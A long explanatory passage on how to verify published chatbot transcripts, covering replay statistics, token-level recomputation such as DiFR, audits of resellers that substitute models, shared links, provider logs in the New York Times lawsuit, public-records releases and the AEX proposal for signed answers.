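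Using "naive" as the test is also a problem, because Bailey and Cora 7 picked the word after seeing the video. Almost any answer contains some phrase that six other answers lack. One of the replayed answers included the phrase "sometimes you need a circuit breaker", and the phrase's absence from the video would be a poor reason to call that answer fake. A fairer test would have defined a category in advance, such as "Claude disparages its own earlier answer", and had someone sort the answers without knowing which came from the video.

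The replay also doesn't show whether Claude was persuaded or merely agreeable. According to the post, Claude finds the lobbying argument persuasive, but a model that gives way to any objection would have produced the same six results. To find out which it was, someone would have to push back with a bad argument, or start with a Claude that favors a moratorium and argue against it.

### How much six runs can show

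Suppose Claude uses the word "naive" in a fixed share of its answers to this question, and each run is independent. If the share is 2 percent, the chance that six runs all lack the word is 0.98 to the 6th power, or about 89 percent. If the share is 10 percent, the chance is still about 53 percent.

The usual upper limit on the true share is the value at which the observed result would be only 5 percent likely. For zero out of six, solving (1 − *p*)⁶ = 0.05 gives a limit of about 39 percent, so the replay is compatible with Claude calling itself naive in more than a third of its answers. Each model had only three runs, so the limit for either one alone is 63 percent.

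| Runs, none with the word | Highest true share still compatible (95% bound) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 149 | 2% |
| 299 | 1% |

It takes 59 runs without the word to rule out that it appears in 5 percent of runs. As a rule of thumb, if the word is absent from all the runs and there are more than a few dozen, the highest share that can't be ruled out is about 3 divided by the number of runs.

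The same calculation gives a lower bound for how often Claude changes its position. Claude reversed itself in all six runs, which would be only 5 percent likely if it did so 61 percent of the time, so the true rate is probably higher. The replay is therefore much stronger evidence for the reversal than against the wording. However, this rate applies to two older models without a system prompt, and more runs would not make that setup any closer to the app on Sanders's phone.

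Someone who asks a question often enough will probably get a rare answer at least once. If an answer has a 2 percent chance of appearing on each try, the chance of getting it at least once in 100 tries is 87 percent (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). Filming a nine-minute conversation 100 times would take 15 hours, so this is an unlikely way to make a video, and there is no evidence that Sanders's team did it. Making 100 attempts with typed questions and screenshots would take an afternoon at most.

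This can happen without anyone being dishonest. If 5,000 people ask a chatbot the same question, about 100 of them will get an answer it gives 2 percent of the time, and they are the ones with a result worth posting.

A campaign can also try out many questions instead of collecting many answers to one question. If staff rehearse ten wordings and film the one that works best, Claude may give the desired answer to that wording nearly every time, so the answer would look typical in a replay. Outsiders can detect this kind of selection only by asking about the same subject in other words.

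### Scoring the published words

A model calculates the probability of every token as it writes, so someone with access to those probabilities can run the published conversation through the model once and see how likely it was to choose each word. For example, this would show if Claude gave "naive" a 3 percent chance after "I was being". This is more efficient than running the model many times to estimate how likely an answer was.

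The probability of a whole answer is harder to interpret. If each of ten tokens had a 50 percent chance, the exact sequence would have a chance of only 1 in 1,024, although nothing about it is unusual. Testers therefore take the negative logarithm of each token's probability, which is about 0.7 for a 50 percent chance and 4.6 for a 1 percent chance, and average these values. The average is called the cross-entropy. Words a person has inserted often raise it above the model's usual level.

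To do this, the tester needs either the model's weights (the billions of numbers that training produces) or an API that returns probabilities for text the tester supplies. The tester also needs the full input, including any system prompt and earlier messages. Outsiders have neither this access to the model nor the full input for Sanders's video.

The score can also be misleading. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) ran a compressed version of the open model Llama 3.1 8B and adjusted its temperature until its average score matched that of the full version. A detector based on the score then did little better than guessing. The score also depends on the subject, since a list of consecutive numbers is far more predictable than a list of random ones, even when the model wrote both. A forger with access to the probabilities could try many wordings of a false answer and publish the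 one that scores best.

### Recomputing the answer

Karvonen and colleagues propose a stricter test that also uses the random numbers used to produce the original answer. Computers usually generate random numbers from a formula and a starting value called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same numbers. Many systems choose a token by adding a random number to each candidate's score and taking the candidate with the highest total. A tester who has the model and the seed can repeat the calculation and see which token the system should have chosen.

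In the earlier tax bill example, "Probably" had a score of 2.5 and "Yes" had −1.0, with two other candidates in between. If the seed adds 0.3 to "Probably" and 1.1 to "Yes" at a temperature of 1, the totals are 2.8 and 0.1, so the model should pick "Probably" over "Yes". A published answer that begins with "Yes" would then be 2.7 short, which is far too large a gap to be a rounding error. With another seed, the additions might be −0.5 and 3.4, for totals of 2.0 and 2.4. "Yes" would then be correct, provided the other two candidates get small additions. A tester who has the seed can therefore distinguish a real answer that had a 2 percent chance from a forged one, which no number of replays can do.

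DiFR, short for "divergence from reference", measures this shortfall for every token, allowing for small numerical differences. The researchers tested it on three open models, generating about a million tokens for each of nine setups per model. When the model ran as specified, more than 98 percent of the tokens matched exactly. With 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly detect a model compressed to 4-bit numbers to save money. Subtler changes usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

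Those results concern whether a company runs the right model in the right way, and they apply to batches of text, whereas Claude's answer to Sanders about lobbying is only about a hundred tokens long. A single retyped word with a large shortfall should stand out even in a short answer, but the researchers did not test edited transcripts. A valid seed, like a signature, also does not reveal whether someone discarded other attempts.

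The main obstacle is that the tester needs access to the model's weights, the full input, the settings, the software that picks the tokens, and the seed. Outsiders can get all of these for an open model if the company running it cooperates. Only Anthropic has Claude's weights, so only Anthropic could run the test, and the public would have to take its word for the result.

A variant of DiFR compares a compressed record of the model's internal calculations and can detect 4-bit compression of the model from just two tokens. The provider has to save this record while the model is writing. Karvonen and colleagues point out that such a record doesn't prove the model wrote the text, because a dishonest provider could make up a text, run it through the real model and save a matching record.

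In principle, a provider could use a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof to show that it did the calculation correctly without revealing the weights. Producing these proofs is still very slow. One system that Karvonen and colleagues cite takes about 2,646 seconds per token for a Llama model much smaller than today's leading chatbots. At that rate, a proof for a 100-token answer would take about three days.

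### Checking that an API serves the named model

Anyone who replays a conversation assumes that the model answering is the one they asked for. This is fairly safe to assume when they pay Anthropic or OpenAI directly, but much less safe when they use a reseller. Resellers attract people in countries the providers do not serve and people who want lower prices.

Several statistical tests can check from the answers alone whether a service is running the model it claims to run. Model Equality Testing, by Gao, Liang and Guestrin, compares the service's answers with a trusted copy's answers to the same prompts. It compares the texts character by character or token by token and tests whether the two sets differ more than chance would explain. A test by Zhu and colleagues takes one answer per prompt from the service and typically 100 from a trusted copy, then ranks the service's answer among them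 by the probability the trusted copy assigns to each. If both run the same model, the service's answer is equally likely to land at any rank, so a cluster at one end over many prompts indicates that the service is running a different model.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used such methods in *Real Money, Fake Models* to audit what they call shadow APIs, which are services that sell access to well-known models without saying how they obtain it. They found 17 of these services in the code behind 187 academic papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. Between September and December 2025, they tested three popular services on eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, for a total of 24 combinations.

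The main identity test was LLMmap, which sends a fixed set of questions and compares the answers with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 combinations matched the wrong model, and three more matched the right one but with unusually large differences. At two of the services, the model sold as GPT-5 looked most like GLM-4-9B, a small open model that costs far less to run.

The shadow services also gave less accurate answers. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's own API for Gemini 2.5 Flash got 83.82 percent right, while the three shadow services averaged about 37 percent. The largest gap was 47.21 percentage points. Price had no clear relationship with how much accuracy a service lost.

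To measure how often these tests make mistakes, Zhang and colleagues tried them on six services of their own, three of which supplied the model they advertised. LLMmap wrongly flagged 3 percent of the genuine cases and missed 5 percent of the substitutions. At a 3 percent false-alarm rate, fewer than one of the 24 combinations should fail by accident, so eleven failures are strong evidence that something was wrong, even though any one of them could be a mistake. Model Equality Testing wrongly flagged 4.67 percent and missed 18.67 percent, mostly because some substitutes give answers very similar to the original model's.

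Passing an identity test is weaker evidence than failing one. The Gemini 2.5 Flash that did badly on the medical questions had passed the LLMmap test at two of the services, and at the third it matched the right model with a somewhat large difference. The researchers suspect that the services ran the real model but cut back its reasoning before answering. A service can also switch models after the test. The audit did not include Claude, and nothing suggests that Bailey and Cora 7 used a reseller, but anyone repeating a conversation should always state which service they used. Guan (2026), in *AEX*, argues from this audit that guessing a model's identity from its answers is not enough, and proposes that providers sign each answer instead.

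### When nobody can repeat the conversation

Even with the right model and settings, a repeat may not produce exactly the same text. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test that sent the same input to a large open model 1,000 times, always taking the top-scoring token, and got 80 different outputs, again because of how requests were batched. Special software can remove this variation if the hardware and everything else stay the same, but big providers run their models on several kinds of chips and keep changing their systems. A replay that differs by a few words is therefore normal, and only a large or consistent difference is meaningful.

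A provider's bugs can make a genuine answer look forged. In 2025, Anthropic disclosed a bug that had kept Claude from choosing the most likely tokens and had gone undetected for weeks. The bug sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. After Anthropic fixed the bug, anyone who had published such an answer would have found it nearly impossible to reproduce.

The input also changes. The system prompt in Claude's apps includes the current date, and Anthropic sometimes revises the rest of it. Search results and remembered chats are even harder to restore. Anyone who repeats the conversation months later is therefore testing a somewhat different system, and the comparison becomes less reliable with each update.

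After the provider eventually retires the model, outsiders can still run it only if its weights are public and they have kept a copy. Otherwise they lose even the imperfect kind of replay that Bailey and Cora 7 carried out, and a newer model with a similar name is a poor substitute. The provider could still run the old model if it has kept the weights, but if it has also kept the original conversation, it can compare the published words with that record instead.

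## Shared links, provider logs and public-records requests

A shared link is the simplest way to let readers compare a published exchange with the provider's record. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all have a share button that creates a page on the provider's site, where anyone with the address can read the chat. If Sanders's team had published a link to the chat behind the video, readers could probably have checked whether Claude called itself naive, and Bailey and Cora 7 would not have needed their replays.

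### What a shared page proves

The provider makes the shared page from the text on its servers, so someone who retypes an answer in the browser can't change what the page shows. If readers trust the provider, opening the link gives them good evidence that the conversation came from the provider's system and hasn't been altered. Readers need to open the link themselves, because a screenshot of a shared page is as easy to fake as any other screenshot. OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* advises people to check that the link leads to ChatGPT's own domain. A forger could build a lookalike page on another domain.

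The title on a genuine page may still come from the user. According to OpenAI's *How to Update a Shared Link*, users can change the title of a shared conversation, so the worker could change it to "ChatGPT admits the bill is a tax increase".

The page usually doesn't show who asked the questions either. ChatGPT's shared links are anonymous by default, and Google leaves the user's name off Gemini's. Someone could put embarrassing questions to a chatbot, share the result and attribute the questions to a minister, and the link would prove only that the conversation took place.

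Whether a shared link shows the whole chat depends on the provider. ChatGPT and Gemini let users share a single answer (Gemini includes the question). The worker who opens a chat by dictating a sentence and then asks about the bill can therefore share only the second answer. This is harder with Claude, because Anthropic's *Share and unshare chats* says that a shared page includes every message sent up to the time of sharing. The dictated sentence would appear at the top.

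Shared pages mostly omit material that the chatbot received outside the visible messages. ChatGPT's pages omit custom instructions and the panel that lists remembered material. Claude's omit attached files and the raw data that Claude retrieved through MCP, a standard for connecting chatbots to other software. The worker could therefore put the dictated sentence in an attached document that readers of the shared chat could not open. Gemini's pages show a little more. If the chat used a Gem, a version of Gemini with saved instructions, the page includes the Gem's name, and the user can choose to publish the instructions too.

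A shared page also shows only one sequence of questions and answers. A worker who generated fifty versions of an answer can share the one that begins with "Yes", and the page will not include the other forty-nine.

### Pages that change or disappear

The user keeps control of the page after publishing it. This table compares the rules for three of the chatbots.

| | Changes after sharing | When the page disappears | Accounts run by an organization |
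|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | The user can update the page | When the user deletes the link, the chat or the account | Only members of the same workspace can open links |
| Claude | The user can update the page | When the user turns the link off | No public links |
| Gemini | None | After six months by default, or earlier if the user deletes the link or any part of the chat | No public links unless an administrator allows them |

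Google (2026) states the rule for organizations' Gemini accounts. For Grok, xAI (2025) says only that anyone with a link can open it and that the user can revoke it.

If a newspaper links to a politician's ChatGPT page and the politician later updates it, new readers may find a longer conversation than the one the newspaper described. Xing and colleagues list this among the reasons shared links make poor evidence, because the links often point to data on a server that can still change. A missing page is also hard to interpret. The politician may have wanted to hide something or, if the link was from Gemini, the service may have deleted it after six months.

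A journalist can guard against both problems by saving the page in an independent web archive on the day it appears and checking that the saved copy includes the conversation. One automatically saved copy of a shared ChatGPT page, *Verify Image Claim* (2026), contains the menus and, in the page's code, a publication time down to the millisecond, but none of the chat. That time presumably shows when the user shared the page, which could be long after the conversation.

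### Shared chats in search engines

In 2025 many users discovered that they had published more than they intended. ChatGPT's share menu then included an option to make a chat visible to search engines. Windows Central's *ChatGPT chats won’t show up on Google anymore* quotes the help page from that April, which said that users could "manually enable" this. That summer the magazine Fast Company found thousands of these chats on Google, more than 4,500 according to Nolan (2025) in *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot*.

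That was an undercount, as a researcher later collected almost 100,000 of the conversations, according to 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google*. They included what looked like confidential contracts, questions about relationships and many requests for LinkedIn posts. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI withdrew the option and called it a "short-lived experiment". The company conceded that it had given people too many chances to share by accident, even though users had to opt in and saw a warning.

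Elon Musk used the episode to promote Grok. Within weeks it emerged that search engines had indexed more than 370,000 Grok chats, including medical questions and at least one password. Grok's share button carried no warning. xAI's help page did say that search engines might index a link if the user posted it publicly, but Nolan reports that Grok's website published the links automatically. Two users whom Forbes contacted did not know their chats were public.

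Shared Claude chats have also appeared in search results. *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2026) describes how Reddit users found a search phrase in July 2026 that brought up a long list of them. Some reportedly contained names, addresses and the keys to cryptocurrency wallets. Anthropic replied that it doesn't give search engines a list of shared chats and that nobody can guess the links. Anthropic's *Public links for shared chats* says that each page now carries an instruction asking search engines not to index it, but that the company can't guarantee all of them will comply. OpenAI also says it doesn't intend its shared pages to appear in search results.

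Indexing helps people check a published chat in one way, by leaving copies with people other than the user and the provider. The researcher's collection probably still contains chats that their users have deleted. But most of those users were not politicians publishing evidence, and indexing reduced their privacy. A politician who wants an exchange to be checkable can post the link and ask an archive to save it, without making anyone else's chats searchable.

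Nolan reports, citing Forbes, that some marketers saw an opportunity in the Grok leak and discussed scripting Grok chats that mention their products, hoping the shared pages would rank well in searches. Such a page would be genuine in that it is on Grok's site and Grok wrote the answers, but the marketers would have decided what the answers said.

### What providers keep

When the user publishes no link, the provider's records are the next best evidence. They can contain more evidence than a shared page, because the provider may also have the deleted turns, the discarded answers and the custom instructions. OpenAI says earlier versions of a user's custom instructions stay in the chat history after the user changes them.

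Providers don't keep these records forever. According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), when someone deletes a chat from a personal account, OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, unless it has to keep the chat for legal or security reasons. In Enterprise and Edu workspaces, administrators decide how long to keep chats. OpenAI also removes API exchanges from its logs after 30 days, and never logs those of businesses with a "zero data retention" agreement. xAI gave the same 30-day period for Grok in May 2025, except for chats it has separated from the user's identity. Those chats are of little help to a fact-checker, who needs to know whose they were.

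If a politician posts an altered screenshot and deletes the chat the same day, the provider normally has at most a month, and possibly much less, to compare the screenshot with the original. An honest politician who deletes a chat for ordinary reasons loses the best evidence for a genuine screenshot just as quickly.

The user can also ask for the records. ChatGPT's data export is more informative than a shared page because it includes custom instructions. But Xing and colleagues note that anyone can edit exported text without leaving a trace, so a published export is not much better evidence than a published screenshot unless someone independent watches the user request and open it.

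The provider also has to find the right chat. According to a court filing by OpenAI (2025), the company compresses its conversation logs for long-term storage and can then search them only by a few details, such as the date, until it decompresses the text. It says it can't find every chat that mentions The New York Times without processing billions of conversations. If a user gives permission and points to a chat in their account, the provider should be able to find it in seconds. An anonymous screenshot with no date would be much harder to trace.

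Even when a search succeeds, the public still has to rely on the provider. Xing and colleagues point out that courts have the same problem. In the criminal case and the product lawsuits mentioned earlier, the authenticity of the chats depended on seized devices, people's admissions or an assumption that nobody had altered the company's logs.

### The New York Times and the deleted chats

Courts can force a provider to keep chats and hand them over. The biggest dispute about this began when The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft over copyright in December 2023, and other news organizations joined. The plaintiffs wanted to see how often ChatGPT had reproduced their articles for users, but users could delete the chats that would show it.

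On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data". OpenAI had to keep chats that users had deleted and that it had promised to erase. The order covered personal accounts, the Team plan and most API customers, but not Enterprise or Edu workspaces. In its objection, OpenAI (2025) argued that the order ignored the privacy choices of hundreds of millions of people and that no evidence justified it.

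District Judge Sidney Stein refused to overturn the order in June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he based his decision on the "permissible inference" that some people delete chats because they have been using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. This is a reasonable guess about some users, although people delete chats for many other reasons.

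The order lasted less than five months. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), from the US District Court for the Southern District of New York, ended OpenAI's general duty to preserve chats as of September 26. OpenAI still has to keep the chats it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also has to keep preserving chats from accounts associated with website domains that the news organizations chose.

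A chat that an American deleted in the summer of 2025 may therefore still exist. OpenAI says only a small legal and security team can access this material, and only to meet legal obligations, so a newspaper checking a senator's screenshot could not get the chat just by asking.

### The fight over 20 million chats

The second dispute was over who could read the logs. The news organizations proposed a sample of 1.4 billion chats in May 2025 and later asked for 120 million. OpenAI offered 20 million, and they accepted. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025) describes the 20 million as a random sample of personal users' chats from December 2022 to November 2024.

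In October the two sides disagreed about how much of the sample OpenAI should hand over. The news organizations wanted all of it, after OpenAI had removed names and other identifying details. OpenAI wanted to search it for text from the organizations' articles and hand over only the matches. In November Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over the whole sample.

OpenAI argued that more than 99.99 percent of the chats had nothing to do with the case. The news organizations themselves estimated that 0.001 to 0.006 percent would be relevant, or 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million chats. The rest might include a letter to a partner, a question about someone's immigration status or a journalist's research. Removing names doesn't fully protect users' privacy, because people often describe themselves in what they type.

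National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains why the courts disagreed. Chats that contain no news articles could still matter because OpenAI argued that its use of the articles was fair, and ordinary chats show what people use ChatGPT for. Judge Wang accepted that users had a sincere interest in privacy but thought it was protected well enough because the sample was small compared with the tens of billions of chats OpenAI holds, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a court order already restricted what the lawyers could do with the evidence.

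OpenAI relied on an earlier case about wiretaps, but Judge Stein thought that secret and possibly illegal recordings raised much greater privacy concerns than chats people voluntarily typed into ChatGPT. He upheld the order on January 5, 2026, and added that the court did not have to choose the least intrusive method.

I think OpenAI had the better argument about proportionality, because its proposed searches would have exposed far fewer strangers' chats. But the news organizations had good reason not to want their opponent to run them. National Law Review points out that when one side controls the search tools, the other can't tell whether the results are complete. The public has the same problem when a provider says it has, or has not, found the original of a screenshot.

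OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* says the company has complied, under controls meant to stop the newspaper from copying chats that aren't directly relevant. In March 2026 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another two sets, of 78 million and 10 million logs. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that these date from before OpenAI added a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text. The order, as quoted by the AI copyright blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), required the two sides to agree on how to remove identifying details from these logs too.

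In July the news organizations asked the court to punish OpenAI, accusing it of deleting chat logs and concealing for two years that it had tools to search ChatGPT's answers for their articles (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). They said an OpenAI employee's testimony contradicted the company's earlier statements (ABC News, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, 2026). If they are right, tracing a screenshot may be easier than OpenAI's account of its compressed logs suggests. In early November the case was waiting for a ruling on summary judgment, which would decide some or all of it without a trial (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

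These chats would be of little use for checking a politician's screenshot. If OpenAI held 20 billion chats, a random sample of 20 million would have about a one in a thousand chance of including the right one, and the politician's name would have been removed from it. The lawyers who can read the sample are not allowed to publish it. The news organizations first asked for chat logs in May 2024 and won the dispute over the sample 20 months later, long after an election campaign would have ended. A court could much more easily order a provider to produce one named person's chat, but only in a lawsuit or investigation where that chat mattered.

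Providers may also lose the ability to check. In its November 2025 post about the lawsuit, OpenAI said it was developing encryption on the user's device that would make private chats inaccessible even to OpenAI. This would protect users from hackers and from demands like those of The New York Times, but it would also prevent OpenAI from confirming that a published chat was real.

### Ministers' and city workers' chats

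Government employees' chats can become public without a lawsuit, because many countries and American states let anyone request official records. In March 2025 Chris Stokel-Walker of New Scientist obtained some of the ChatGPT exchanges of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, under the Freedom of Information Act. Kyle had asked why small and medium-sized British businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts would help a minister reach a wide audience. He had also asked ChatGPT to define terms such as "antimatter" and "digital inclusion".

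Kyle's department had refused an earlier request because the history mixed personal and official chats. It agreed when New Scientist asked only for the official ones.

Later that year Nate Sanford, a reporter for the public broadcasters Cascade PBS and KNKX, obtained thousands of pages of ChatGPT logs from the Washington State cities of Everett and Bellingham. City staff had used ChatGPT for e-mails to residents, policy documents and letters, including one in which Bellingham's mayor supported a grant application by the Lummi Nation, a Native American tribe.

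These releases are useful evidence because the person in the chat didn't choose to publish them. A politician who posts a screenshot can look for a flattering answer, but Kyle had no obvious reason to expect that anyone would read his questions about podcasts. A large release also makes repeated attempts harder to hide, since the logs could show every time a city employee asked the same question.

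But a records office usually gets the chats from the employee's account, not from the provider, and neither OpenAI nor anyone else has to confirm that the copy is accurate. The main safeguard is the law. In Britain, for example, it is a crime to alter or conceal a record to prevent its release to someone entitled to see it. A bigger problem is that the release may be incomplete. Somebody in Kyle's department had to decide which chats were official, and outsiders could not see what that person left out. Officials can also keep chats out of a release by using a personal account that the records office doesn't know about, or by deleting them before anyone asks for them.

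### Would official accounts help?

An official account would solve some of these problems, because the employer could keep the chats and the employee would not have to find them. The US Senate already has something like this. In TMZ's *Sen. John Kennedy Says He Uses Special Senate Version of ChatGPT* (2026), Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, says senators can't install any AI program they like on Senate devices, but that the Senate has approved a version of ChatGPT for them. He says he uses AI for research "all the time" and does not seem sure whether OpenAI can see what senators type.

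If the Senate's version works like OpenAI's other products for organizations, administrators can decide how long to keep the chats. They could then confirm a senator's screenshot without OpenAI's help, but only if the Senate chose to. The federal Freedom of Information Act applies to executive agencies and not to Congress, so journalists and political opponents couldn't use it to demand the chats.

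Official accounts can also make voluntary disclosure harder. As the table above shows, outsiders can't open links from a ChatGPT workspace, and organizations' Claude accounts can't create public links. These rules protect confidential work, but a senator who wanted to publish a genuine exchange from an official account would probably post a screenshot instead of the link they could share from a personal account.

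Much of this material would never go through an official account, because campaigns buy their own software separately from senators' offices, and staff can always use personal phones. A rule requiring official accounts for official chats would help substantially with ministers and city workers, whose records the law covers. For senators and candidates, the rule's effect would depend on whether they also agreed to let someone check the records.

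### Archives of chatbots' answers

Researchers can also build their own records by regularly asking chatbots the same questions and storing the answers. For *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election Season* (2025), Sarah Cen, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues put a survey of more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024. They varied the content and form of the questions, for example by adding demographic descriptions, and later published the data.

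The repetition lets others see how a model's answers changed during the campaign, including after updates. The researchers also used the answers to study what the models associated with each candidate and who they implicitly predicted would win.

A collection like this would have been valuable in the dispute about Gemini and Modi because it would have preserved answers from before Google changed the system. Daily answers about Modi, Trump and Zelenskyy would have shown whether Gemini treated the three men differently and whether the published answer was unusual.

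An archive can't confirm a particular private chat. Cen and colleagues' data contain the answers that models gave the researchers, and a campaign worker may have got a different one by chance or because of custom instructions. If the archive has a very similar answer from the same week, the screenshot is more plausible, but a forger could have copied the wording from the archive. If it has nothing similar, the worker may have asked something the researchers did not.

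The number of stored answers also matters. Suppose an archive asks a question once a day for 30 days, the model stays the same, and no answer begins with "Yes". By the same calculation as for the word "naive", the model could still begin with "Yes" up to 9.5 percent of the time. At that rate, someone who regenerated the answer fifty times would almost certainly get at least one "Yes". Lowering the limit to 1 percent would take about 300 answers to the same question, so a researcher with a fixed budget has to choose between asking many questions and collecting many answers to a few.

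Readers also have to trust the people who run the archive. The researchers can easily reduce this problem by publishing a hash of each day's answers that evening, so that anyone can later check whether they have changed the data to fit a controversy. The hash would not prove that the answers came from the named models.

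## AEX, a proposal for providers to sign each answer

A provider could digitally sign every answer when it sends it, instead of waiting for someone to question a screenshot. The user could then publish the answer with its signature, and anyone with the provider's public key could check it, even after the user had deleted the chat and the provider had erased its logs.

### Early calls for signed answers

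The idea that providers should sign their models' answers is nearly as old as ChatGPT. In May 2023 the Harvard Library Innovation Lab published an article that showed a real screenshot of a ChatGPT answer and then a fake one, made by retyping the answer in the browser. The writer urged companies such as OpenAI to sign what their models write. The signed data could include the model, the date, the prompt and whether the exchange was part of a longer conversation, though the writer warned that these details might reveal too much about what users had typed.

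The article also proposed a "hashes common", a shared database to which AI companies would send the hash and date of everything their models produced. Anyone could then look up a text that had no signature. But changing a single comma changes the hash, so the database would need a way to recognize near matches.

Users of OpenAI's API have asked for much the same thing. In *Feature request*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a programmer wanted to prove to strangers that a text had come from OpenAI. The company can store an API response under an ID number, but only someone with access to the programmer's project can retrieve it. The programmer asked for a public verification page or a signature. Someone objected that OpenAI's models run on thousands of servers, some of them outsourced, and that a secret key shouldn't be in so many places. The programmer answered that a separate, better-protected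 service could do the signing. In another thread, also called *Feature Request*, a user asked both OpenAI and Anthropic to sign every reply so that intermediary companies couldn't alter it.

In March 2026, Guan worked out in detail how providers could sign each answer. AEX, short for "attestation extension", adds a signature to existing APIs without changing anything else about them. Guan was mainly concerned about resellers that swap models, but the same signature would let a reader check an AI transcript that a politician publishes.

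### How AEX signs an answer

Programs exchange data with most chatbot APIs in JSON, a text format made up of named fields. A typical request has one field for the model's name and another for the list of messages, including earlier turns and the new question. To request a signature, the program adds a field called "attestation". It can also mark the signature as required, in which case a service that can't provide one should return an error instead of an unsigned answer.

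The provider first puts the request and the answer into a standard form. Two programs can write the same JSON with different spacing, a different field order, or 1.0 instead of 1, and any of these differences would change the hash. The standard form removes them but leaves the text of each message as it is, so an extra comma in the answer still changes the hash.

Next, the provider calculates two hashes with SHA-256, a widely used hash function. In simplified form:

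request hash = hash(request, random number)

answer hash = hash(answer)

The random number comes from the user's program. It makes identical questions produce different hashes, and it helps the program notice if someone sends it an old answer with an old signature. It does less to keep the question secret because it is sent with the signature. Someone who obtained the signature without the chat could still hash likely questions until one matched.

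The provider then puts both hashes into one object, along with its own name and optionally the time, and signs the whole object:

signature = sign(request hash, answer hash, provider's name, time)

To check a published exchange, the reader's software gets the public key from a fixed address on the provider's website. It recalculates both hashes from the published text, compares them with the signed ones and verifies the signature.

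Chatbots usually send an answer in small pieces while the model is still writing. If the provider signed each piece separately, a reader could tell that every piece was genuine but not that one was missing. AEX therefore links the pieces in a chain, which starts from the request:

chain₀ = hash(request hash)

chainᵢ = hash(chainᵢ₋₁, hash(i, pieceᵢ))

Here *i* is the piece's number. The last value in the chain replaces the answer hash and depends on the question, every piece and the order of the pieces.

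In a toy version, a user asks, "Will the bill raise taxes?" and the model answers "Probably not." in two pieces. As in the earlier toy signature, the hash of the question is the sum of its letters (245) divided by 33, keeping only the remainder. That gives 14, where the chain starts. For each piece, the provider doubles the current value, adds the piece's letters and again keeps the remainder. "Probably" adds up to 91, and 2 × 14 + 91 = 119, which leaves 20. "Not" adds up to 49, and 2 × 20 + 49 = 89, which leaves 23, the value the provider signs.

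| Published question | Published answer | End of the chain | Matches 23? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the bill raise taxes? | Probably not. | 23 | Yes |
| Will the bill raise taxes? | Probably. | 20 | No |
| Will the bill raise taxes? | Yes. | 11 | No |
| Will the bill cut taxes? | Probably not. | 24 | No |
| Will the bill raise taxes? | Probably yes. | 23 | Yes |

Changing "raise" to "cut" in the question reverses the meaning of the exchange without altering the answer, and the check detects the change because the chain starts from the question. But it misses a change from "Probably not" to "Probably yes", because the letters of "not" and "yes" both add up to 49. Nobody has found two different texts that give the same result with SHA-256.

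### What the reader has to see

A reader can check an AEX signature only with the complete request and the complete answer. A newspaper that quotes one sentence would have to link to a file with the rest. This protects against selective quotation, but it can also expose private information. A user who mentioned an illness earlier in the conversation can't cut that message out before publishing, because the hash would no longer match.

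The user's program can choose to have the signature cover only part of the request. Guan included this option because companies that pass requests along often add harmless fields, such as tracking numbers. Some APIs keep the system prompt in its own field, and the campaign worker could misuse the option by leaving that field out of the signature. The choice is part of what the provider hashes, so checking software can detect it, but readers wouldn't know about it if the software showed them only a green check mark.

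Some companies change requests on purpose. A news site's chatbot might add "Answer neutrally" to each question before sending it to Claude. In AEX, such a company can sign a receipt containing hashes of the request before and after the change. Similar receipts exist for changes to answers. A reader can tell from the receipts who made a change, but may not be able to see what it was. Guan says that AEX also can't show that the change was reasonable.

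Guan built a working prototype, which passed all 60 of its automated tests. Checking an answer typically took between 0.5 and 1.5 milliseconds, so computing time shouldn't deter anyone from checking. The prototype used a simulated provider that returned fixed answers, so the tests don't show how AEX would perform with a real model and millions of users.

Guan stresses that a valid signature doesn't prove that the answer is true, that the model received no hidden prompt, that a particular set of weights produced the answer, or that the company signing it is honest.

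### Ways to cheat with signed answers

A forger who can't break the cryptography can still try to get a misleading answer signed. Providers could help prevent some of these tricks by adding a flag for user-supplied turns and separate fields for the system prompt and the exact model version, which Guan's design doesn't include.

The simplest trick, telling the model what to say, still works, because the provider will sign the answer even if the campaign worker dictated it. An instruction in an earlier message is part of the signed request, but the signature may not cover one in a consumer app's custom instructions, because the provider's servers may add those after the request arrives.

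A signed hash of the system prompt would help if readers had something to compare it with. Anthropic publishes the prompt it uses in some of its chats, so a reader could fill in the date and hash that prompt, and a match would show that the chat used it unchanged. The hash of an unpublished prompt would show only whether two chats had the same one. A signed statement that custom instructions and memory were both off would be more useful than a hash of them.

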